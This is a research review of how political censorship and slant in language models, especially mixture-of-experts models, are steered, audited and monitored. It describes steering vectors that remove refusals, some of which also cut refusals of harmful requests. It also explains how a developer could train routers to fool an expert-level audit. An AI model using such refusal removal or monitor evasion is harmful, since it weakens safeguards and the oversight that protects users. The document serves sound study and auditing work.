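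In both dense and mixture-of-experts models, a small component can contribute to refusal without controlling it. Feed-forward blocks, which experts replace in a mixture, accounted for about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal in Qwen3-8B, although other tests in the study found larger effects. If mixtures are similar, even a perfect edit to the experts would leave much of the refusal signal in place.

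### Fewer refusals and more propaganda

In the Qwen family, Frank saw refusals fall while narrative steering rose on 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Chinese Communist Party talking points), and Frank averaged the ratings over the answers that weren't refusals.

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average steering score |
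|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals fell from 25% to zero between the last two generations, but they had risen before that. The scores were already near the top of the scale in 2024, so the table is better evidence of persistent propaganda than of a shift from refusal to propaganda. Two of the Qwen3.5-9B responses counted as answers were also short censorship scripts that the judge tagged as similar to refusals.

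Sixteen questions are a small sample for inferring a trend, and Frank shows in the same paper how small samples can mislead. In a screen of 46 models with eight prompts, Kimi-K2 refused Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones, but the gap was 9 points with 32 prompts.

As a control, Frank notes that all the models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events. This is only limited reassurance, because the party's talking points would rarely come up in an answer about, say, the Kent State shootings. Human coding is better evidence. Raters classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as propaganda and none of GLM-4-9B's, and two raters agreed well on that category. Nobody has checked the perfect scores of the Qwen3.5 models in this way.

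### Too little steering and too much

A direction can also target skipped reasoning, which Dahlke and colleagues may also have affected by switching off experts in R1. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied three dense models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On 1,455 sensitive prompts, the models skipped their reasoning 60 to 75% of the time and refused 25 to 44% of the time. Nearly all the refusals came without reasoning. Another 33 to 44% of the prompts led to answers with neither reasoning nor a refusal phrase, and these answers often followed the government's position.

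To find a direction, the researchers scored each prompt by the probability that the model would end its reasoning at once minus the probability that it would begin to reason, then weighted the hidden states by these scores. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model against this direction made it much more likely to reason.

The evidence about the model's answers consists of examples. In one, when asked about Taiwan's independence, the model first skipped its reasoning and gave an answer defending the One-China principle. At a strength of −0.5, it produced reasoning and an answer that described the issue as complex. At −1.5, its answer recognized Taiwan as an independent nation. The researchers present this as a way to counter censorship, but the last answer takes a side in a dispute. No setting is marked as neutral, so the choice of strength partly determines the stance.

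### Steering a mixture without selecting experts

García-Ferrero and colleagues adapted this approach to Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are used per token. They added a vector to the hidden state after selected layers and left the routers unchanged. They did not choose experts or record which ones ran, although the edit may well have changed the routing in later layers.

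Detecting refusals required a better method because Qwen often answers with the government's position instead of declining. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged the answers and counted such evasions as refusals. Each prompt's score, from −1 for compliance to 1 for refusal, was the average over five answers. Qwen always chose its most probable next token, so the five answers should have been practically identical, and averaging mainly smoothed out inconsistency in the judge.

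Their best vector also took account of how much the hidden states vary on prompts that the model answers:

$$\tilde v = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\left(\bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{answered}}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures the variation and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose refused and answered prompts differ by 2 in each of two dimensions, but answered prompts have a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Ignoring $\lambda$, the vector is (0.5, 2). The second dimension gets more weight because a difference of 2 is more unusual there.

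The researchers tested the vectors on 340 sensitive prompts about China and 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse:

| Model and vector | Political refusals before | After | Harmful requests refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B mixture, simple difference | 92% | 33% | 99% | 81% |
| 80B mixture, best vector | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| 4B dense reasoning model | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
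| 4B dense chat model | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

The researchers calculated the simple difference only from prompts about China. For the other three rows, they used 5,209 prompts, which also covered code, maths, ordinary conversation and harmful requests.

The researchers suggest that the larger model keeps political and safety refusals separate because of its size and its mixture-of-experts design. The table can't establish this, because they tried eight vectors on the mixture model and only one on each dense model, and several of the eight weakened safety refusals in the mixture model too. The 99% is the best result of the eight, so a fair comparison would also try eight vectors on each dense model.

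The best vector may also have removed too many refusals. The researchers considered a refusal rate of 30 to 40% reasonable on this set because some prompts ask for help with insurrection or other serious crimes. The steered model refused only 24%, so it presumably answered some prompts they would have wanted it to refuse.

Adding a fixed vector to every token harmed other abilities unevenly. Accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 96.7% to 96.1%, but accuracy on a hard engineering exam fell from 76.9% to 67.7%. This is clearly a side effect, since political refusal has no obvious connection with engineering.

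Steering in the opposite direction raised refusals of questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts. It had a similar limit, because at the strength needed to make the model refuse all political questions, the model also refused most general ones.

The researchers did not measure whether the new answers were true.

### A feature for the Chinese government's positions

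Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for any differences between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, rather than for a known behaviour as Frank and García-Ferrero and colleagues did. They used a crosscoder, which describes the activations of two models with one set of features, but reserved 5% of the features for each model. A reserved feature cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations, so it is more likely to represent something distinctive to its own model.

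One of Qwen's features was linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 rated Qwen's answers as more aligned with the party when the feature was strengthened and less aligned when it was weakened, and the answers stayed coherent. The feature had almost no effect in Llama.

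Qwen3-8B is also the model whose output included made-up events after Frank removed a direction. The crosscoder result suggests that Frank's choice of direction or the strength of the edit caused those errors, and that factual information in the model can be separated from censorship. But Jiralerspong and Bricken rated alignment and coherence rather than accuracy, so their steered answers could contain errors too. Scoring both edits for accuracy on the same questions would show whether this explanation is right.

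The feature seems to combine a subject with an attitude towards it. When the researchers strengthened it on prompts about other countries, Qwen began to write about the Chinese Communist Party. This may be fine for removing propaganda, but it makes the feature a poor general control for political stance.

The broad feature appeared in all five training runs, each of which used different settings. Narrower features, such as those for Hong Kong's status and Chinese lending abroad, appeared in only two or three. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers recommend the method for finding candidates that need further tests.

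They also compared GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model had a similar party-alignment feature, but this is a weak replication because the model shares its origin with Qwen. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to recite, so removing the refusal again did not ensure a correct answer.

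### Left and right in several languages

Researchers have steered partisan stance directly in dense models, but it is still unknown whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model respond to it. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to separate liberal from conservative texts, using 1,280 examples of each. The best probe reached 90% accuracy. They then pushed the outputs of the 256 heads with the best probes towards the liberal or the conservative average.

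The effect of steering was measured with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. In English, steering moved the model's answers in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the instructions, with almost no unusable answers. The same steering vectors, computed from English texts, also moved its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

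The side effects were much larger outside English. At one strength, liberal steering raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. Conservative steering in Romanian raised it from 2.9 to 37.1 at its worst. When more than half of the answers are unusable, a shift in the overall position means little. The edits were also extreme, moving each head's output by 20 to 30 times its normal standard deviation along the direction.

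Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, tried to improve transfer between languages. They rotated the activations for each language to match the English ones as closely as possible, then steered all languages with a single vector in the shared space. They also varied the strength with the model's uncertainty $u$:

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\max}(1 - u), \qquad u = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

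If four possible next words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $u$ is 0.68 and the edit runs at about a third of full strength. The formula is meant to correct confident, biased answers most, but confidence is a poor sign of bias. A model is also confident when it names a capital city or completes a common phrase, and the formula corrects those answers just as strongly.

In two dense models with 7 billion parameters, the method brought the average stance in most languages close to zero and gave more consistent results across languages than separate vectors did. Before steering, however, the reported averages for German, French and Spanish were already statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model could also average zero, and so score as neutral, by taking far-left positions on half of the statements and far-right positions on the rest.

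Even without steering, measurements of a model's politics are unstable. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models' positions on the same test changed between English, Spanish and French, by amounts that varied greatly between models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues that a model's apparent politics depends on which test researchers use. A vector that moves a model on the Political Compass might therefore do little on another questionnaire, and neither steering study tested this. Gurgurov and colleagues also forced the model to choose one of four options, so their result does not show whether steering would change an essay on the same subject.

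### Experts compared with directions

Two studies compare the approaches in the same models, and both favour directions. *THESIS-MoE* found that conditional subtraction reduced the influence of a user's belief more than rerouting did in all three mixture-of-experts models it tested, although rerouting also acted on more tokens. Marbut and colleagues found that directions from whole layers suppressed general refusals better than directions from single experts.

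Neither study tested censorship or partisan stance. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no head-to-head comparison for either. The nearest substitute is to set the work of Dahlke and colleagues beside that of García-Ferrero and colleagues, since both drew their sensitive prompts from the same public collection:

| | Ten experts off | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
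| Sensitive prompts | 1,360 | 340 |
| Reduction in refusals | 52% | 74% |
| Government's position counts as | an answer | a refusal |
| Refusals of harmful requests | not tested | 99% before and after |
| General abilities | no visible loss | loss of 9 points in engineering |
| Random comparison | one set of ten experts | none reported |

The vector method performed better than the expert method, but García-Ferrero and colleagues tuned their vector method far more than the expert method was tuned. With as much tuning, the expert method might have performed as well.

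Neither masking experts nor removing directions is clearly more precise. Masking an expert affects fewer tokens, but most of them may be unrelated to politics. Removing a direction applies to every token but barely changes those whose activations contain little of that direction. The most precise expert edit so far is Ternovtsii and Bilak's rewrite of a place-name expert, in a tiny model designed for the purpose.

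The side effects are hard to compare because one study used demanding exams and the other used 80 conversational questions. A fair comparison would test both families on the same exams, at strengths that remove the same share of refusals.

Finding experts can also take more data than computing a direction. Dahlke and colleagues needed 756 prompts to find theirs, while Frank needed 48 to compute a direction. The more elaborate vector for Qwen3-Next required about 26,000 judged answers. Crosscoders need far more data still. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs, with 131,072 features, on 100 million pairs of activations. But a crosscoder can find differences between models that nobody thought to look for, which neither a list of experts nor a simple direction can do.

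Neither directions nor lists of experts transfer easily between models. Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, and refusals went from five to four out of 48. This was almost certain to fail, because nothing makes two separately trained models use the same position in the hidden state for the same thing. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the shared features of their crosscoder to translate a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen, and it had a similar effect in both. Expert numbers are just as arbitrary, so expert 37 in one model does not correspond to expert 37 in another. Nobody seems to have tried to translate a list of political experts.

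Both families of methods have changed the text that models write about censored subjects. Rerouting has not achieved as much for stereotypes or religion. Only directions have shifted stance, and only in questionnaire answers. Frank's study is the only one in which human raters scored slant after an edit. Three of its four models had few refusals to remove, and the fourth replaced Tiananmen Square with Pearl Harbor.

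## What an expert-level audit could and could not detect

Most audits of political behaviour score a model's answers to questions without looking inside the model. An audit of experts needs those scores too, because it has to compare each expert's activity with them.

### Audits of output

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports an audit of DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025. The researchers took 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China's politics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

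Only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or an empty reply. For the others, the researchers compared the answer with the reasoning that R1 wrote before it:

$$\text{relevance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{topic keywords in the answer}}{\text{topic keywords in the reasoning}}$$

If the reasoning contains four keywords and the answer contains one, the score is 25. For 72 topics (11%), the score was zero, meaning R1 used at least one keyword in its reasoning and none in its answer. None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero.

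An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed all 72. But keyword counts are crude, because a frank answer that uses synonyms can score zero, while an answer that repeats every keyword inside a party slogan scores 100. The comparison topics also include no harmless topics about China, so the audit cannot separate political sensitivity from Chinese subject matter.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have written without suppression. They prompted DeepSeek-V3 with R1's reasoning and treated the reply as the expected answer. For 52 topics about specific events, the word "transparency" appeared in the expected answer but not in the real one. However, "review", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve" were missing from the real answers even more often. V3 would naturally use such words if it took the reasoning for an essay to assess, so the unusual prompt may explain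 part of the difference.

Audits of the same model can disagree widely. Webster found that R1 censored about 85% of a set of sensitive prompts, while *Information Suppression* found about 13% with a different set. The difference in prompts is a likely cause. One of the 646 topics in *Information Suppression* is simply "VPN", and a request to comment on it is much gentler than a pointed question about Tiananmen Square. *Information Suppression* suggests instead that the higher rates in earlier work came from smaller models trained on R1's outputs. That can't be right, because Naseh and colleagues tested R1 itself and found censorship in at most 0.3% of the smaller models' responses.

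An expert-level audit has the same problem, because two auditors who disagree about which answers count as censored will end up with different lists of experts.

### Varying one thing at a time

CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, used a better design in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 places, first in English and then in Mandarin. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China displaced material about the place. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

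The topic mattered much more than the country. Questions about food and geography got normal answers almost everywhere except Taiwan, while questions about human rights or political opposition often triggered official Chinese positions, whichever country they concerned. On the ten most affected topics, language mattered too:

| Model | Answers with substantial Chinese insertions, English | Mandarin |
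|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | about 14% | about 14% |

Each question was run only once per language, through an online service whose providers may add hidden instructions. The table is still useful for planning an expert audit. An auditor who compared GLM-5's clean English answers with its slanted Mandarin ones would find experts that handle Chinese text and could easily mistake them for political ones. Qwen3.5's answers are slanted about as often in both languages, so it would be a safer model to start with.

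An expert-level audit should independently vary the topic, the question's stance and language, and the model's response. The auditor can choose all of these except the response. Running one prompt repeatedly until the model gives both a plain and a slanted answer does not help much, because the prompt's tokens go to the same experts every time. Only the answers' tokens could go to different experts, and since the answers use different words, that difference could reflect wording rather than slant.

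The auditor therefore needs several wordings of each question. With 20 topics, two stances, two languages and ten wordings, there are 800 prompts in 80 groups of ten. Within each group, the auditor compares the routes for wordings that got a slanted answer with the routes for those that got a plain one. Groups with only one kind of answer can't be used for this comparison. If every prompt ends with the same sentence, such as "Please answer in one paragraph", the auditor can also compare how the model routes those identical words.

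For each token, the routing log should record the scores of all the experts in every layer, the experts selected and their weights. The difference for expert $e$, averaged over the $C$ groups that contain both kinds of answer, is then

$$d_e = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[p_c(e \mid \text{slanted}) - p_c(e \mid \text{plain})\Big]$$

where $p_c$ is the fraction of tokens in group $c$ for which the router selects that expert. A positive $d_e$ means that the expert runs more often before slanted answers.

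### About 307 false suspects

Even if none of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B is related to political slant, testing each one at a 5% significance threshold will flag about 307 of them on average (0.05 × 6,144). If an audit flagged 350 experts as political, that would be only about 43 more than the average expected by chance.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

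| Threshold for each expert | Experts flagged by chance, on average |
|---|---|
| 5% | 307 |
| 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.00081% (5% divided by 6,144) | 0.05 |

To decide whether an expert passes, the auditor needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. A permuted-label test measures this by shuffling the labels "slanted" and "plain" among the wordings in each group, recalculating the differences, and repeating the process many times. The auditor should shuffle the labels of whole prompts rather than individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens tend to share experts.

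With $B$ shuffles, the smallest p-value the test can produce is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching 0.00081% would take at least 122,879 shuffles. About 1,000 are enough if the auditor instead records only the largest difference among all 6,144 experts in each shuffle. If this maximum exceeds 9 percentage points in only 5% of shuffles, any expert whose difference in the unshuffled data is above 9 points counts as significant. This method also accounts for experts in a layer competing for the same eight places. It works best if the auditor first divides each expert's difference by its usual variation, so that the busiest experts don't set the threshold for all the others.

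Both corrections are strict and could discard experts that do matter. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{6144} \times 0.10$$

If that is the 60th, whose limit is about 0.00098, the auditor keeps 60 experts and expects about six to be false leads. Six false leads are acceptable in a shortlist for further tests, but not in a public accusation that a developer built political components into a model.

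### Reasoning experts as a worked example

Nobody seems to have run this whole audit on political behaviour, but a study of reasoning used nearly the right method. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) examined whether particular experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are associated with particular steps in solving a problem. They collected 330 pieces of the model's reasoning from each of six datasets covering maths, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. GPT-5.5 labelled every sentence or clause as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion.

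For each label and dataset, the researchers listed the ten experts in a layer whose selection rates rose most above their averages for that dataset. In layer 12, lists for the same label from two datasets had an average overlap of 0.51 (experts on both lists divided by experts on either), or about seven shared experts out of ten. When the researchers shuffled the labels within each piece of reasoning, the overlap was still 0.20, so the true labels produced about two and a half times the overlap expected by chance. This is a respectable result, but much weaker than the 12-fold difference found by comparing with two random lists of ten, which would overlap by only about 0.04.

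The next test was whether experts chosen on one dataset could identify the same behaviour in another. In layer 36, the average AUC was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing, with 0.86 for reflection and only 0.63 for execution. Dropping the first five tokens of each segment, which often contain giveaways such as "Wait", lowered the average only to 0.73. Classifiers given only the words also did worse than those given the router's scores. A political audit could copy this method by choosing experts using questions about Tibet and Xinjiang, testing them on questions about Hong Kong, and checking that they outperform a simple word count.

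Wang and colleagues then suppressed experts to see whether the model would stop rechecking answers it already had. They chose the experts using development problems and tested the effect of suppressing them on separate benchmarks. Across four models and four benchmarks, suppression shortened the outputs by a median of 30%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Suppressing random sets of experts of the same size made the outputs longer in 14 of 16 cases.

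The random sets could have been better matched. In layer 12, the top-ten lists carry 15 to 23% of the routing weight, while ten evenly used experts would carry 8%. A political audit should compare the experts it suspects with others that run equally often. Still, a difference in use alone would not easily explain why one set shortens the text and the other lengthens it.

In a test on 100 maths problems, suppressing reflection experts made the model's text 5% longer, even though overthinking looks like too much reflection. Suppressing 200 planning experts made the text 22% shorter. The model still planned, but its next plan was more likely to be to finish. An expert's label therefore did not predict the effect of suppressing it. Similarly, suppressing the experts most associated with slanted answers might leave the slant unchanged, or change something that nobody had thought to measure.

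### Scoring slant in the answers

After masking a suspect expert, the auditor has to score the text the model writes, since probabilities can change without changing the text. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, offer a workable method for American politics. They give a model the same request about two opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. One automated judge compares the two answers for slanted writing, using a list of 38 techniques such as adding caveats to only one side's case. Another scores each answer's helpfulness.

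Both scores are needed because a model that hedges everything scores high on balance but low on helpfulness, and one that argues for whatever the user asks does the reverse. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for balance and 76% for helpfulness, compared with 21% and 52% for the dense model Qwen3-14B. If masking an expert raised the balance score without lowering helpfulness, that would be good evidence that the expert contributes to slant.

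But the choice of pairs is political. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan, and many people would dispute that they are counterparts. The judges are language models with leanings too, so human raters should check a sample of their judgments.

### Finding a suspect component

The audit is most likely to succeed with refusals, because switching off ten experts in DeepSeek-R1 has already reduced them. For political slant, the best realistic outcome is a shortlist of experts. In an invented example, an auditor might start with 6,144 experts, keep 60 after correcting for multiple tests, drop half of those because the result doesn't hold on new topics, and find that masking five of the remaining 30 changes the text. The shortlist would be useful even if none of the five were purely political.

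The auditor would learn much less from an empty list, because small effects spread over hundreds of experts could all fall below the threshold. The auditor should therefore state in advance how large an effect the audit can detect.

### Comparing versions

Comparing two versions of a model is easier in one respect, because the auditor can keep the prompts fixed while only the model changes. The versions must share an ancestor, because expert numbers don't correspond across unrelated models. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 would be a natural pair, but Naseh and colleagues compared them on 10,030 prompts, all of which R1 censored. This selection excluded any prompt that V3 censored and R1 answered, which exaggerates the difference between the models. A fair comparison would choose the prompts without looking at either model's answers.

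Very little training can make a model censor a topic. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a dense 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on three maths and science benchmarks differed by less than four points from those of the same model trained without the 30 answers, so nobody would have noticed the censorship from the benchmarks.

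Someone could test whether routing would have revealed the slant by repeating the experiment with a mixture-of-experts model. They would train one copy with the 30 answers and one without, then give both to an auditor who doesn't know which is which. This is the best test of the whole approach I can think of, because an audit that misses a deliberately planted slant shouldn't be used to declare another model free of slant.

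An auditor with the weights of both versions can also subtract one set from the other to see which experts changed most, without running any prompts. This would detect retrained experts even if the developer left the routers alone. But most changes between versions have nothing to do with politics, so the auditor would still need prompts to find out what a changed expert does.

Outsiders have rarely been able to compare several versions of a closed model. Until recently, external evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

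### Monitoring live traffic

A monitor would check the model's routes during use and flag suspicious ones. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, built one for a different problem, which is that models that read images often accept a false premise. If a user asks "What color is the dog?" about a picture with no dog, the model may invent a colour.

The researchers recorded the router's probabilities for all 6,144 experts in a vision version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, at the tokens that name the object. They trained a linear classifier on these probabilities to predict whether the object was missing. When the classifier predicted that it was, they asked the model the question again and told it to check that the object was there.

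On new pictures from the same collection, the classifier had an AUC of 0.999. In a control on a second model, classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.515. On a smaller test set from that collection, the extra check raised accuracy from 67% to 89%.

On a different collection of pictures, the AUC fell to 0.81 and the alarm threshold was no longer suitable, producing false alarms for 79 of the 115 pictures that contained the object. Most of these false alarms did little harm, since the extra check turned only about 7% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Final accuracy still rose from 83% to 96%.

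Political monitoring would be harder for three reasons. First, people disagree about whether an answer is slanted, whereas a dog is either in the picture or not, so the training labels would be much worse. Second, the monitor acts before the model answers, when it could at best recognize a sensitive question, and Frank found that models that censor nothing also recognize sensitive questions. Third, the remedy works because the model can detect that there is no dog when told to look, but a model with a trained political slant might defend its answer when told to check it.

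This kind of monitor also doesn't depend on locating the behaviour in particular experts. The largest weight in Guo and colleagues' classifier accounted for only 0.16% of the total weight, and a classifier that used the average hidden state, with a third as many inputs, had an AUC of 0.998. A company that already runs the model could monitor the hidden state instead with almost no loss of performance.

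### What would escape

The most serious gap is that ordinary experts can produce slant without any change in routing. Suppose an expert runs on every news story about a protest, and its output favours the word "demonstrators" in one version of the model and "rioters" in another. The routing logs at that layer could be identical for both versions. To find the difference, the auditor would have to put the expert's output from one version into the other and check whether the wording changes to match.

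An audit of routing also misses shared experts, because the router never chooses them. Wang and colleagues excluded them from their routing analysis for this reason. An auditor can still test a shared expert by swapping its output between matched prompts. This is better than switching the expert off, which would disrupt the processing of every token.

Attention can also carry slant. In dense models, Frank traced much of the signal for refusal to attention heads, and in mixture-of-experts models the influence of a user's stated belief also passes partly through attention. If a signal from attention causes later layers to avoid a subject, an expert-level audit may attribute the avoidance to the experts that act on the signal and miss its source.

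Some censorship happens outside the model. Four of the 12 failed requests in the 2025 audit of R1 returned the error "Content Exists Risk" from a filter in DeepSeek's online service, which an auditor with only the downloaded weights would not see. The model might also be given hidden instructions, which an auditor would need the deployed system to find. A model might also omit an event because its training text did, in which case there is no component to switch off.

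A developer who knew the method could also try to defeat it. Routers are trainable, so the developer could penalize differences in how sensitive and harmless prompts are routed. The logs would then show little difference between them, even though the experts still produced slanted text. The auditor's best protection would be to keep some prompts secret and to use swaps and masking as well as logs.

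### Who could run such an audit

Anyone with enough hardware can record which experts an open-weight model uses for each token and switch experts off. OLMoE needs only modest hardware for this, but DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and needs far more. Ordinary customers of closed models see only text, and developers often don't disclose whether a model is a mixture of experts. An outsider would need the company's permission to audit the experts in a closed model.

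Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators such access, for other purposes. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October the company began to let a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator of advanced AI models, work inside it with nearly the same access as its own staff. METR will publish its own risk assessments. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in certain categories, including information about model architectures. That category would probably cover a finding such as "expert 37 in layer 12 promotes refusals", although METR could say publicly whether it thought the redaction was justified.

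In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

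Neither project is about political output. The closest topic is manipulation, since a model that covertly argues for a political party is manipulating its users. But reviewing a company's tests for manipulation is very different from logging 6,144 experts.

Access to models' reasoning has become less rare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. That access would be enough to repeat the comparison of reasoning and answers on closed models without inspecting or altering any experts.

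### Chinese and American rules

China's rules give developers a direct reason to shape political output. Measures from 2023 require providers of generative AI to "uphold core socialist values", as CEIAS explains. A technical standard in force since November 2025 also requires providers to prepare a 2,000-question test before launch. The model must handle at least 90% of the questions acceptably, by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

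China's official requirements limit refusals and demand approved answers, which rewards providers whose models steer users toward the approved narrative. Audits that only count refusals are therefore a poor check on Chinese models. The requirements all concern output, so a provider can pass without knowing which part of its model produces the approved answers. An expert-level audit would mainly interest foreign users of open-weight Chinese models who want to know whether the political training can be separated from the rest.

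In the United States, the most relevant rule is a July 2025 executive order on government purchasing, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers were not to intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's output unless the user asked for them or could readily see them.

Internal evidence could help in judging whether a developer slanted a model "intentionally", as the order puts it. An output audit can show that a model leans to one side, but not whether the developer meant it to. If an expert changed sharply between two versions of the model and the slant was traced to that expert, that would be a clue, though training data can produce the same pattern by accident. Records of how the developer trained the model would be better evidence. The order also told officials to avoid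 demanding model weights where practicable, so agencies are unlikely to ask for an audit of experts.

### Training models to keep a behaviour in one place

Instead of searching for political experts, a developer could try to create them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a general method in *Gradient Routing*. During training, a model adjusts its parameters $\theta$ after each batch of examples. The method lets chosen examples adjust only chosen parameters. In its simplest form,

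$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta L(x)$ is the adjustment that example $x$ calls for, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $m(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros that blocks the adjustment everywhere except in the chosen place. If a developer sent every example of party propaganda to one expert in this way, removing that expert later should remove much of what the model learned from them.

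This would make an audit far easier, because the auditor would start with one named expert instead of 6,144 and would not need to correct for multiple tests. The auditor would mainly have to remove the expert and check that the behaviour was gone, including on new topics and after a little further training.

However, Falke and colleagues' models predicted text worse when every token of a language had to go to that language's own experts. Politics would be harder to confine to particular experts than a language, because every party uses words such as "tax".

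Labelling is the larger obstacle. A developer can label text about elections fairly easily, and could probably confine a good deal of knowledge about them to a few experts. But to confine slant, someone would have to decide which of millions of documents are slanted, and any bias in those decisions would end up in the experts that nobody planned to inspect. The method also works only if the developer is honest, because a developer who wanted to hide a slant could leave it unlabelled.
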